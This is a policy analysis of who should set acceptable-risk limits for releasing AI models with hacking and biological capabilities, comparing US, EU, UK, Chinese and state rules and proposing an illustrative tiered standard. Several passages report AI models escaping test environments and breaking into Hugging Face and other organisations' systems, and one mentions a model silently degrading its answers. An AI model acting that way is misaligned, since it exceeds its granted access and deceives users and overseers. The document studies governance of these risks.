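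This is a good argument for leaving much of the measuring and day-to-day control with developers, but a weaker one for letting them choose the acceptable level of risk, because a limit on harm need not change with each model. If a legislature decided that a release may add at most a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a billion-dollar attack, the same limit could apply to next year's models, however they worked.

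Developers' expertise still matters to the choice. A regulator that did not understand jailbreaks might demand that a model have none, which no developer could achieve. Developers should therefore supply evidence about what is possible and what it would cost. But knowing how a model works does not give anyone special authority to decide how much danger a hospital's patients should face.

### Candidates for choosing the level

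The signatories of the September accord would leave the choice with developers. In their joint statement, quoted in The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, they write that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", though they acknowledge that turning the measures into law over time may make sense. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the accord a positive step in many ways.

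Outsiders have little reason so far to rely on this arrangement. Stelling and colleagues scored the safety policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria. None of the companies documented a process for setting its risk tolerance, and nearly all scored 0% on seeking outside guidance or public input. Google DeepMind got 10% for mentioning research and information from industry forums. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, and the scores cover only written commitments, so some companies may consult more than they publish. But a company that consulted widely would have an obvious reason to mention it.

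An industry body is better placed to standardise tests than to decide how much risk the public should tolerate. It could at least stop companies from undercutting one another. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and the Frontier Model Forum already compares its members' thresholds. But the companies at those meetings share an interest in releasing their products, and they might choose requirements that only large companies can meet. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, worries that fear of AI could lead to decisions that benefit established companies, according to BOL News' *Pentagon’s Emil Michael urges Trump administration to reject government stakes*.

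Security agencies can help measure risk because they have intelligence on attackers and weak systems. They are a poor choice for setting the acceptable level, because they do much of their work in secret and some of them break into foreign systems, which gives those agencies their own uses for a model that writes exploits. An agency could give a regulator a classified estimate of the threat while the limit stayed public.

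A civilian regulator could publish a draft limit, take comments and explain its decision. Koessler and colleagues note that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission consulted the public on its safety goals, and that US oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons. The stricter limits show that a standard can give vulnerable people more protection than a limit on total risk to society would require. Just Security proposes giving the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, or a new agency the power to pause a release after testing the model. It compares this to a bank stress test.

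The proposal deals mostly with enforcement. Just Security favours a harm threshold like California's for the acceptable level, so someone would still have to tell the regulator how likely such a harm must be before it acts. The regulator would also need enough expertise to challenge a developer's estimate and enough independence not to be swayed by the companies it deals with regularly.

Legislatures have the clearest authority to set the acceptable level, and Khlaaf and Myers West want governing and legislative bodies to set it. But legislatures struggle to agree. Just Security reports that US bills on the most capable models, including the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026, have repeatedly stalled in committee. Legislators also lack the time to revise a number whenever the evidence changes. They could instead write the principles into law, such as which harms count and whether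 benefits can offset them, and have a regulator propose a number for the legislature to approve or reject.

Some officials would rather use the courts. Michael contrasts Europe's advance regulation with holding companies responsible under existing law when products fail. The White House task force plans to develop standards from existing criminal and civil law, according to The News International's *Scott Kupor reveals how the 'Super Intelligence' task force will push AI*, though legal experts warn that product liability and anti-hacking laws were not written with AI models in mind. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force started work in October with a 120-day deadline.

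Courts can compensate victims and decide, after hearing both sides, whether a company took reasonable care. The threat of large damages may also make developers more careful before release. But courts usually act after the harm, the victim of a cyberattack may never learn which model the attacker used, and no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic. Britain's long-running dispute over "gross disproportion" suggests that courts would also take a long time to set a usable level of acceptable risk.

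A citizens' assembly brings together members of the public to hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. In *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, Xiyue (2026) argues that in AI governance, assemblies are well suited to judging what a society values and how much risk to bear for it, and to reviewing later whether institutions acted legitimately. They are badly suited to diagnosing a technical incident, which takes speed, specialist knowledge and sometimes dangerous information. Xiyue suggests that an assembly set limits on officials' emergency powers in advance.

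In the case of Fable 5, this approach would have had citizens decide beforehand what kind of safeguard failure justified a suspension, and perhaps review the decision in July, but it would not have required them to read Amazon's report overnight.

Citizens' assemblies on AI are practical to run. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes one in French-speaking Switzerland, in which 40 citizens produced 20 proposals. But voters cannot remove an assembly's members, and the organisers influence the result by choosing the experts and the questions. An assembly would work better as an adviser to a legislature than as a replacement for one.

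The most defensible arrangement is therefore for a legislature to set the principles, a civilian regulator to propose and publish the level, and citizens to advise on the value judgments. Researchers have not settled who should have a say. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists defining acceptance criteria tied to real harms as an unsolved problem, and assigns it to developers, standards bodies, researchers and affected members of the public, but not to regulators or legislatures.

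### What risk the public would accept

Researchers at the University of Queensland have asked people directly. Their survey of 933 Australians, whose technical report dates from November 2025 according to University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026), covered catastrophic risk from AI in general. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, gives the main results:

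| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Should AI be at least as safe as commercial aviation? | 94% expect it to be |
| Would you support a 10-year delay in advanced AI to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%? | 80% would |
| Would you accept a 1% risk of catastrophe in return for solving climate change and living 20 years longer? | Half would not |
| Do you trust technology companies to ensure AI safety? | 23% do |

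A majority supported even a 50-year delay. These answers show a strong preference for caution, but they do not yield a usable limit. If half of the respondents rejected a 1% risk of catastrophe, up to half may have been willing to accept it for a large enough reward. That risk is 300,000 times the risk of death on a commercial flight, which Noetel gives as 1 in 30 million. The two figures also measure different things, since the first is society's risk of a disaster and the second is a person's risk on a single flight.

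The same mismatch affects the claim in Noetel's title. It compares aviation with forecasts of a 2% to 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, so the multiple depends heavily on how one converts between risk per flight and risk over most of a century. Those forecasts also cover every kind of AI catastrophe, so they don't show how much risk one release adds.

AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports an online survey of 1,007 likely US voters on 10 and 11 June, just after the release of Fable 5 and just before its suspension. Respondents preferred government-led safety standards over company-led ones by 62% to 24%, and required government review of the most capable models over voluntary review by 65% to 22%. Majorities of Democrats (67%) and Republicans (61%) preferred government-led standards. Support for required review was lower among voters under 35, at 50%.

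The margin of error was 4.2 percentage points, much too small to explain such gaps, but it does not account for the respondents having come from panels that people choose to join. Support for federal oversight also ranged from 59% to 78% across eight wordings of the question. The pollsters usually included the main objection to each option, which makes the result more convincing than if they had simply asked whether safety is good. But they asked about types of regulation, and a voter who wants the government to set the standard may still have no view on whether it should allow a 1 in 1,000 risk or a 1 in a million one.

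People who have time to discuss the subject might give steadier answers. Organised public discussions of AI have mostly covered other questions. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* involved 202 people from across the United States and another 52 from Colorado in October 2025, and dealt with algorithms that make decisions about consumers. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*, 99 people at a day-long event in Edinburgh discussed skills, infrastructure, health data and democratic oversight, and the event led to a call for a full assembly.

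The closest result comes from a forum on AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users. Stanford FSI reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones, but were open to those with safeguards such as privacy protection or user control. This closely resembles HSE's idea of a tolerable risk. An assembly could consider the same kind of question about a model that finds software flaws, using figures for the attacks it might enable and the repairs it might speed up.

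### The risk of abuse of power

The Cato Institute objects that a body that can block a model can also use that power against a company it dislikes. The US executive can already impose heavy sanctions on an AI company, but no specific statute or set of criteria governs when it may do so. It does not have to publish its reasons or meet any threshold of evidence, and the company has nowhere to appeal. A president could therefore call a product dangerous when the real complaint was that the company was uncooperative or its model "too woke".

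Cato also sees this as a free speech issue. People use AI to write, argue and publish, which the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects, and no current rule limits the government's powers to the riskiest uses. Voluntary agreements do not solve the problem if companies sign them under threat. In October, the Pentagon's Emil Michael vowed to use export controls and other executive tools against AI companies that do not cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*.

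The Stimson Center, a foreign policy think tank, notes in *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) that the government turned towards reviewing models soon after a public clash with Anthropic over the military use of Claude. Stimson says this raises understandable concern that officials could use model reviews and export controls to discipline companies as well as to reduce risk. It also warns that restricting access concentrates power in a few companies and agencies, and draws money and attention away from repairing vulnerable systems. The administration had proposed cutting $700 million from the 2027 budget of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency.

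None of this proves that the Fable 5 suspension was a punishment. Amazon had reported a real finding, and the National Security Agency had reviewed it. But Commerce imposed the controls in a private letter, and some of its details were still unreported when ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* discussed it. Outsiders therefore had no good way to rule punishment out. Cato goes a little too far when it claims that a company cannot turn to the courts, since one of Anthropic's customers did sue. But without a standard, a judge would find it hard to decide whether the government had acted fairly.

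The best reply to the objection that governments would abuse a power to suspend AI companies is that a published rule makes abuse harder. Suppose the rule allowed a suspension only if a developer left a severe jailbreak unfixed for more than a day. A government that suspended one company over a minor jailbreak, or ignored a severe one at a friendlier company, would be visibly breaking its own rule. The suspended company could cite the rule in court, and journalists could compare the two cases. A rule limited to stated harms, such as deaths and damage from cyberattacks, would also give officials no basis for acting against a model over its political content.

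Officials can still abuse published criteria. They can write a vague test such as "a risk to national security", choose which companies to investigate, or keep the evidence secret. Preventing this takes further rules that apply the same tests to every comparable model, require written reasons, and allow a quick appeal to someone outside the agency. Even then, a future government could change the criteria, though it would have to do so in public.

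Cato's concern is stronger in a country whose government cannot yet block a model, because a new standard with enforcement powers would create the danger there. In the United States the government already has this power, and a public standard could supply the criteria, reasons and appeals that Cato complains are missing.

Without the government, developers would still have discretion. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, signs of distillation (training a smaller model on a larger one's output) caused the model to give weaker answers without telling the user. Researchers objected, and Anthropic apologised and made the switch to weaker answers visible two days later. Stimson would reduce everyone's discretion by relying less on restrictions and more on openness and better defences. Better defences would lower the risk of any release, but repairs take months, and in the meantime someone has to decide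 who gets the model. Stimson accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos.

### People in other countries

An American legislature answers to American voters, but attackers can use an American model against a hospital anywhere. Suppose a release would add $900 million a year to the damage from cyberattacks, two-thirds of it abroad. A regulator with a limit of $500 million would block the release if it counted all the damage, and allow it if it counted only the $300 million at home. A public standard therefore has to state whose losses count. The argument from accountability is uncomfortable here, because even a democratic body does not answer to the foreigners it puts at risk.

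A country cannot protect itself from a model released abroad by setting stricter limits at home. Banning the model keeps it from local defenders, while attackers elsewhere can still use it against them. The most important decision is therefore made where the developer is based, or wherever someone first publishes the weights.

They can also lose access without any say. After the June export controls, Stimson warned that the threat of another cut-off could push some countries towards Chinese models. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) reported that, as of early June, the UK's AI Security Institute had tested Mythos, Anthropic had offered the EU access, and OpenAI had granted the European Commission access to its own cyber model. It added that most other governments and central banks had nothing comparable and risked becoming dependent on US firms for their security.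 Anthropic expanded access to more than 15 countries that month, which still left out most of the world.

Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, sees two options for middle powers, the countries that matter internationally but do not lead in AI. They can align with the United States or China, offering data, energy or favourable treatment in return for access to models. This may bring benefits, but it does not guarantee them the best models in a crisis. Chatham House prefers the second option, which is to coordinate with each other. An existing network that includes the EU, the UK, Kenya and Japan already shares information about AI risks and could support teams that respond to attacks across borders. Countries that negotiate as a bloc would also have some leverage, since AI companies want their trust as customers and want to avoid widespread disruption themselves.

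Coordination would help these countries most with measuring risk and responding to attacks. Chatham House acknowledges that the network was not built for political decisions, so it could warn its members that a model was dangerous but would have no power over the model's release. A bloc with a large market could go further by requiring developers to meet a shared limit before they could reach its customers, but that would give it little influence over a developer that publishes weights for free.

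Some campaigners want the people at risk to have a more direct say. Tech Policy Press' *Could a Global Citizens Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race* points to a permanent Global Citizens' Assembly as a possible model for AI. That assembly launched in New York in September 2024 with backing from Brazil, Ireland, Vanuatu and others. A similar one could ask people in countries without early access what risk they would accept, and on what terms. It could not bind the US or Chinese governments, but once those answers were on record, a regulator that published its reasons would find it harder to ignore harm to people abroad.

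## What governments have required and published

No government appears to have published a limit on how much risk a model's hacking or biological capabilities may create. Several have adopted orders, laws, guidance or agreements that affect releases. These differ in whether they state a level of risk, who judges whether a model meets their criteria, whether those criteria are public, and whether anyone can use them to stop a release.

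### The US executive order of 2 June 2026

The White House order of 2 June is the closest thing the United States has to a general rule on releasing models with advanced hacking abilities. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to create a test and a voluntary framework for companies.

Officials use a classified test to measure a model's cyber capabilities and to set the threshold at which the model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA, which spies on foreign communications, decides whether a model qualifies after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The agencies can share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company may learn how its own model did.

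Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner gets the model. It can also work with officials to choose those partners, with the aim of making critical infrastructure more secure.

The section ends by stating that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an early, unsigned draft would have made the scheme compulsory, and that Trump abandoned a later draft in May that gave the government 90 days. Just Security argues that he could not lawfully have created a licensing system without an existing law to base it on or a new one from Congress.

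A company that planned to give partners a model on 1 October could let the government test it from 1 September, the maximum of 30 days. It could also offer two days or no access. The order doesn't specify what happens if the results alarm officials. They could ask for a delay, but the company could refuse.

The classified capability threshold determines which models are reviewed, but the order doesn't set a level of risk at which a model would fail that review. Publishing the threshold would tell developers which models the government wants to see early, but not which ones it considers too dangerous to release. The threshold also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological virus wouldn't be covered.

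The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that developers may not know in advance whether a model meets the threshold, and that the public cannot comment on the threshold, as it usually can on a federal standard. The firm also thinks foreign companies may hesitate to give their models to an American intelligence agency. This is a weakness in a scheme meant to catch dangerous models early, because some of the strongest open-weight models come from China.

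### The framework of August 2026

The administration finished the framework by its deadline at the start of August. A White House official confirmed that it provides for voluntary tests of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). Officials would not say what else it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

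On 4 August, officials discussed the framework with companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. Before the meeting, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, had hoped for a national framework with "defined criteria, timelines". Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, called the secrecy "baffling". SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026), which reports both remarks, also describes the early access differently from the order. It says companies would provide a model at least 30 days before the public gets it, whereas the order allows up to 30 days before trusted partners get it. If partners got a model two months before the public, the government could first see it about two months later under SiliconANGLE's version than under the order. The reporter may have paraphrased loosely, but nobody outside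 the process can check.

The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) listed things outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The second question matters a great deal to Britain, because its AI Security Institute depends on American companies for access to their models.

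In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Conner also argues that the scheme is voluntary in name only. He points to the export controls on Anthropic's models, imposed ten days after the order, and to OpenAI's agreement two weeks later to limit its GPT-5.6 preview at the government's request. He thinks these steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single one does. He imagines a president secretly giving one party's campaign early access to a model as a "trusted partner" while refusing the other's.

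The Center for American Progress is a left-leaning think tank with a clear motive to criticise Trump, but Ropes & Gray had already warned in June that voluntary participation could become an expectation. The evidence that companies feel pressure is strong. Still, the term "licensing system" goes a little too far, because licence applicants normally know what to submit and what counts as passing. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* is more accurate in calling the arrangement the worst version of a licensing regime, because the June controls were not based on any formal testing process or agreed threshold.

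Several senators have written to the administration asking for information about the framework. Members of Congress have introduced two related bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, which Conner describes as early attempts. He would let the executive restrict a model temporarily if it discloses the restriction and courts can review it.

### Testing agreements and the September accord

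The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, works under separate agreements with developers. In the spring of 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, having renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. CAISI can test these companies' models before and after release. The reported terms don't set a score that a model must reach or let CAISI block a model that does badly.

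The department soon took down its press release, reportedly because of sensitivities within the White House (Washington Technology, *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines*, 2026). CAISI has published evaluations of Chinese models such as DeepSeek's, so it can evidently describe a model's abilities publicly without revealing dangerous details.

The accord of 29 September covers more kinds of risk than the June order. Its six signatories agreed to monitor their models' capabilities for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and to ensure that the models do not break into systems in unintended ways. The second promise came after Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI admitted that models had reached outside their test environments. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the accord is two pages long and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies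 should police themselves. The accord sets no penalty for a company that breaks its promise, though the company would face embarrassment and perhaps the anger of a government that has other ways to hurt it.

### NIST's draft guidance on misuse

The US government once began to write public guidance on this problem. In July 2024 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, published a first draft of AI 800-1, its guidelines on the misuse of dual-use models.

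In its draft, NIST asked each developer to list how particular attackers might misuse its model and to set a risk threshold for each kind of misuse. The developer would weigh the model's benefits, consider how much cheaper or easier the model made an attack, and record the level of risk it considered unacceptable. It would then widen access, whether by offering the model online or by publishing its weights, only if the risk was within its own tolerance.

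Companies that followed the draft would have had to name their limits, but they could have chosen almost any. One developer might have tolerated a 1 in 100 yearly chance of a billion-dollar attack and another a 1 in 100,000 chance, and both would have followed the guidance.

In *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, their comments on NIST's draft, Schuett, Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford advised against tying release decisions to estimates of risk. They wanted the draft to refer to thresholds more broadly, so that developers could also use capability thresholds. Two of them had helped Koessler develop the same argument. They also wanted developers of the most capable models to prepare a safety case before release.

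The second draft of the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) no longer recommends a risk threshold or a record of the level of risk a company considers unacceptable. It instead recommends that a developer match safeguards to the capabilities it expects and explain why they are adequate, taking into account its own "organizational risk tolerances". If the safeguards prove inadequate, the developer should decide whether to modify or delay the release. This is closer to the approach Schuett and colleagues favoured, but outsiders would learn less about how much risk the company was prepared to take.

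The second draft did add one idea that a public standard could use, a margin of safety between the risk a developer estimates before release and the risk the model may pose in the real world. Suppose a company will tolerate a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a serious attack and estimates the chance at 1 in 1,200. With no margin, it could release the model. If it allowed for the real risk being five times its estimate, it would have to reduce the estimated risk to 1 in 5,000 before release. The draft recommends a larger margin for risks that are more severe or less certain, and notes that attackers will keep learning how to use a model after its release.

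NIST took comments on the second draft until 15 March 2025, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert. By then Trump had revoked the Biden order that called for the guidance. NIST has since published other documents in the series, including AI 800-4 on monitoring models after release, but does not seem to have finished AI 800-1. In May 2026 a NIST official conceded that the agency's standards cannot keep pace with a technology like AI. That is a good reason to leave test methods out of a long-lived standard, but a limit on harm would stay current for longer.

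### The Seoul commitments

Companies made their most explicit promise about unacceptable risk at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. A few more joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, and explain how the company chose them. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

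The commitments set a limit and a duty to stop, but the companies only partly kept them. Twelve companies published frameworks, fewer than had signed the commitments. Stelling and colleagues found that none of the 12 documented how it set its risk tolerance, although the commitments had asked for almost exactly that.

The duty to stop has also weakened. Anthropic dropped most of its if-then rules in February 2026, and OpenAI's policy lets it relax its requirements if a rival is less careful. The commitments let each company decide what counts as adequate mitigation, so a determined company could probably defend almost any release. For example, OpenAI could reasonably say that it kept its commitment when it released GPT-6 Astra, because it judged the safeguards sufficient.

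### State laws in the United States

California turned part of the Seoul promise into law. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires developers that build the largest models and have over $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework. The framework must explain how they define thresholds for capabilities that could cause a catastrophe and how they decide whether their safeguards are good enough for release. They must also publish a report when they release a new model, protect whistleblowers, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

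The Act defines catastrophic risk by the harm threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion, but sets no acceptable probability for such an event. A developer that breaks its own published framework can be fined up to $1 million, so a company that promised there never to release a model above a stated level of risk would make that level enforceable in California. This gives cautious companies a reason to write vaguely. The fine is a weak deterrent, since $1 million is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that the duty covers.

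New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027, but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated amendments that removed this ban. The ban would have left a court or regulator to decide what "unreasonable" meant.

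Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier AI developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster. An auditor can find that a company ignored its own rules. This matters because outsiders currently have to take the company's word that it followed them. But this kind of audit cannot make up for a rule that was too lax.

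Neither California's law nor New York's lets a regulator stop a release, and the Illinois law is not known to do so. All three could lose force, because Trump told federal agencies in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws, and the White House proposed in March 2026 that Congress replace them with a single national standard, according to Ropes & Gray.

### The European Union

The European Union goes further than any American state, because it can take a model off the market. Its AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to test and secure them, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. Most leading developers have signed the Code of Practice, which explains how to meet these duties.

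The Code sets no common limit on systemic risk and has each company set its own criteria for accepting it. The company must define measurable tiers of risk, based at least partly on a model's capabilities, and justify how it will use them to decide whether a risk is acceptable. It must also allow a safety margin for error. If the risk is not acceptable by these criteria, the company may not release the model. The Code adds this prohibition to the ideas in the two NIST drafts.

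Unlike the Seoul commitments, the EU rules let a regulator check a company's judgment. Companies give their full frameworks to the Commission's AI Office, while the public may see only a summary. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself and require a provider to reduce a serious systemic risk. It can also require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

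This is the strongest power over dual-use models that any of these governments has written into a public law. But a company does not need the Commission's approval before it releases a model, so the Commission will usually act afterwards. It can protect only the EU market, and recalling a model does little once people have downloaded the weights. The Act also sets no numerical threshold for intervention.

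The first cases may not settle that question, because they concern accidents during testing. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude had entered the systems of three organisations after a mistake by its testing partner, Irregular, gave the model access to the real internet. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December but could wait until January. Officially, the Commission has only asked for information. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that it received the companies' replies on 24 November.

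Some lawyers argue that the Act does not apply to models still in testing. A Commission official answered that it does apply once a model escapes the test and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. If the Commission proceeds, it will have to judge whether the companies assessed and reduced the risks well enough. Its reasons could give other developers their first real indication of what the Act requires, even though nobody had decided to release these models.

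### Britain and China

The British government created its AI Security Institute without legal powers to demand a model or block its release, so the institute depends on companies' cooperation. It publishes detailed test results, such as those from Zero Energy, but does not set a score at which a model would be too dangerous. In 2024 the government promised requirements for developers of the most powerful models, but by the end of 2025 it had not introduced a bill.

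China has published numerical pass marks, though mainly for risks other than dual-use capabilities. Rules from 2023 require companies to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering the public an AI service that could influence opinion. A technical document from 2024, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, sets out the tests. In a sample of at least 1,000 questions, at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

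Setting separate limits for the two kinds of error is sensible. The tests mostly cover the content of answers, including political content, discrimination and privacy, so a model could pass them and still be very good at writing exploits. A 95% refusal rate would be far too low for hacking, because an attacker can keep trying. The rules apply to services for the public in China and do not directly govern weights that a Chinese company publishes for the rest of the world.

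### How the rules compare

"None" in the second column means that the document sets no common limit on the risk from dual-use capabilities.

| Measure | Level of risk | Who judges | Is the criterion public? | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order and August framework | None; classified capability threshold | NSA director | No | No, though the government has used export law |
| CAISI testing agreements | None reported | CAISI tests, the developer decides | No criterion reported | No reported power |
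| September accord | None | The company, its auditor and its board | No common criterion | Only the company can |
| NIST AI 800-1 (draft) | None; each developer sets its own | The developer | The guidance is; a company's limit need not be | Only the developer can |
| Seoul commitments | None; each company defines "intolerable" | The company | Partly, in company frameworks | Companies promised to stop themselves |
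| California SB 53 | Harm line without a probability | The developer; the state can fine it | Yes, in the company's framework | No |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | No stated probability | The developer; the state can fine it | Yes, in the company's framework | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | None known | The developer, with an outside auditor from 2028 | No common limit known | No known power |
| EU AI Act and Code | None; each provider sets its own | The provider, then the Commission | Partly | Yes, within the EU |
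| UK testing | None | The institute tests, the developer decides | Many results are; there is no pass mark | No |
| China's rules on public AI services | Pass marks for content, none for hacking skill | The company tests, the authorities review | Yes | Yes, for public services in China |

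## What public guidance could contain

A government could draw most of the content for a published limit from company policies, existing tests and older safety rules. Jackson and colleagues say a good threshold should be clear, based on evidence and practical to apply. They also want it to include numbers, even uncertain ones, so that people can tell when a model is getting close to the threshold.

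### The parts of a guidance document

Guidance of this kind would need seven parts:

- A harm line with a probability, because a line alone does not limit how likely the harm may be.
- Capability tiers described in words. A developer needs to know roughly which rules will apply before it finishes a model. Descriptions also last longer than test scores, because testers have to replace a test once models can solve all of it.
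- The safeguard performance expected at each tier. Outsiders can check a measured block rate, but they can't check whether safeguards are "sufficient".
- The users who may have access. Without this, a hospital or a small software project cannot tell whether it qualifies for early access.
- The treatment of defensive benefits. A developer that may subtract any benefit it can think of will nearly always pass.
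- The evidence and confidence required. Otherwise a developer could run a few easy tests and stop when the results looked good.
- A date or event that triggers revision, since both the models and the attackers change.

The tiers are hard to define. Ferren and Nguyen's *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight* points out that, in the US scheme, a definition that is too narrow lets dangerous models through untested, while one that is too broad overloads the few people able to do the testing. It adds that a model that looks unremarkable alone can become a potent hacking tool inside an automated system. A tier should therefore describe what the model can do with the tools an attacker would give it.

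The lower tiers should also take effect before a model becomes too dangerous to release. According to the Frontier Model Forum, several companies' policies already have medium and high levels that trigger precautions well before the risk is intolerable.

On access, the US order lets officials help choose "trusted partners" but gives no criteria for them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that NIST publish criteria based on what an organisation does. A water company could then see that it qualified, and a rejected applicant could cite the criteria in an appeal.

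On evidence, the Frontier Model Forum says a single test is unlikely to show whether a model has crossed a cyber threshold. Developers often test at three points: before adding safeguards, after adding them, and as close as possible to release, because late training can change what a model can do. Guidance should also say what happens after a bad result. In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, published in June, Rosen and O'Brien of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, asked for clear expectations about how companies will act on the government's findings before they release a model more widely.

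### A specimen for cyber capabilities

Every number in this specimen is illustrative. Five rules apply at all tiers:

- Limit: a release may add at most 1 in 1,000 a year to the chance of a single cyberattack that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. All releases together may add at most 1 in 100. A release may also add at most $500 million a year in expected damage from smaller attacks.
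- Confidence: the developer compares these limits with a cautious estimate, one that has only a 1 in 20 chance of being too low. Safeguard scores must hold with 95% confidence.
- Benefits: prevented damage counts towards the $500 million limit, but only for patches that users have installed. It does not count towards the limits on very large attacks.
- Doubt: if the evidence fits two tiers, the higher one applies.
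- Revision: every six months, or at once if an open-weight model reaches Tier 3 or if attackers exploit serious flaws at twice the previous year's rate.

| Tier | What the model can do | Safeguards (illustrative) | Who may use it (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Speeds up a trained person's work but cannot carry out an attack | Refuse plainly criminal requests; no required score | Anyone, including by download |
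| 2 | Lets an untrained person carry out an attack that used to need a professional, or takes over an ordinary company network alone | Block 99% of prohibited requests and no more than 5% of legitimate ones; fix severe jailbreaks within 7 days | The public, on the developer's servers; open weights only if the model meets the limits with no safeguards |
| 3 | Finds unknown flaws in well-protected systems and writes working exploits for them without human help | Block 99.9% of prohibited requests and no more than 10% of legitimate ones; fix severe jailbreaks within 1 day or suspend the function | Vetted defenders for 90 days, then the public with exploit writing blocked; no open weights |

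"Severe" could mean CJS-3 or higher on Anthropic's jailbreak scale. The combined limit for all releases is enough for ten models at their individual limits, so a developer that stays well below its own limit leaves more of the combined limit for others.

### An imagined release

Suppose a developer wants to offer the public a new model called Kestrel. In tests without safeguards, Kestrel takes over a simulated company network in 8 of 10 attempts, which puts it in at least Tier 2. Given the source code of a well-known browser, it also writes a working exploit for a previously unknown flaw in 1 of 20 attempts, although the testers had turned off the browser's sandbox.

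The developer argues for Tier 2 because a browser without its sandbox is not well protected. The testers reply that an attacker can easily run the model 20 times, and that other models have gone on to escape the sandbox. Under the doubt rule, Kestrel goes into Tier 3, but someone still has to judge that the testers' doubt is reasonable.

Kestrel's safeguards then block all but two of 3,000 prohibited requests. That rate of 99.93% is above the required 99.9%, but at 95% confidence the true failure rate could be as high as 0.21%, about twice what Tier 3 allows. To pass, the developer needs no more than two failures in about 6,300 requests, which it eventually achieves. The testers have to decide what counts as a separate request, because 6,300 rewordings of one prompt would be much weaker evidence than 6,300 different methods.

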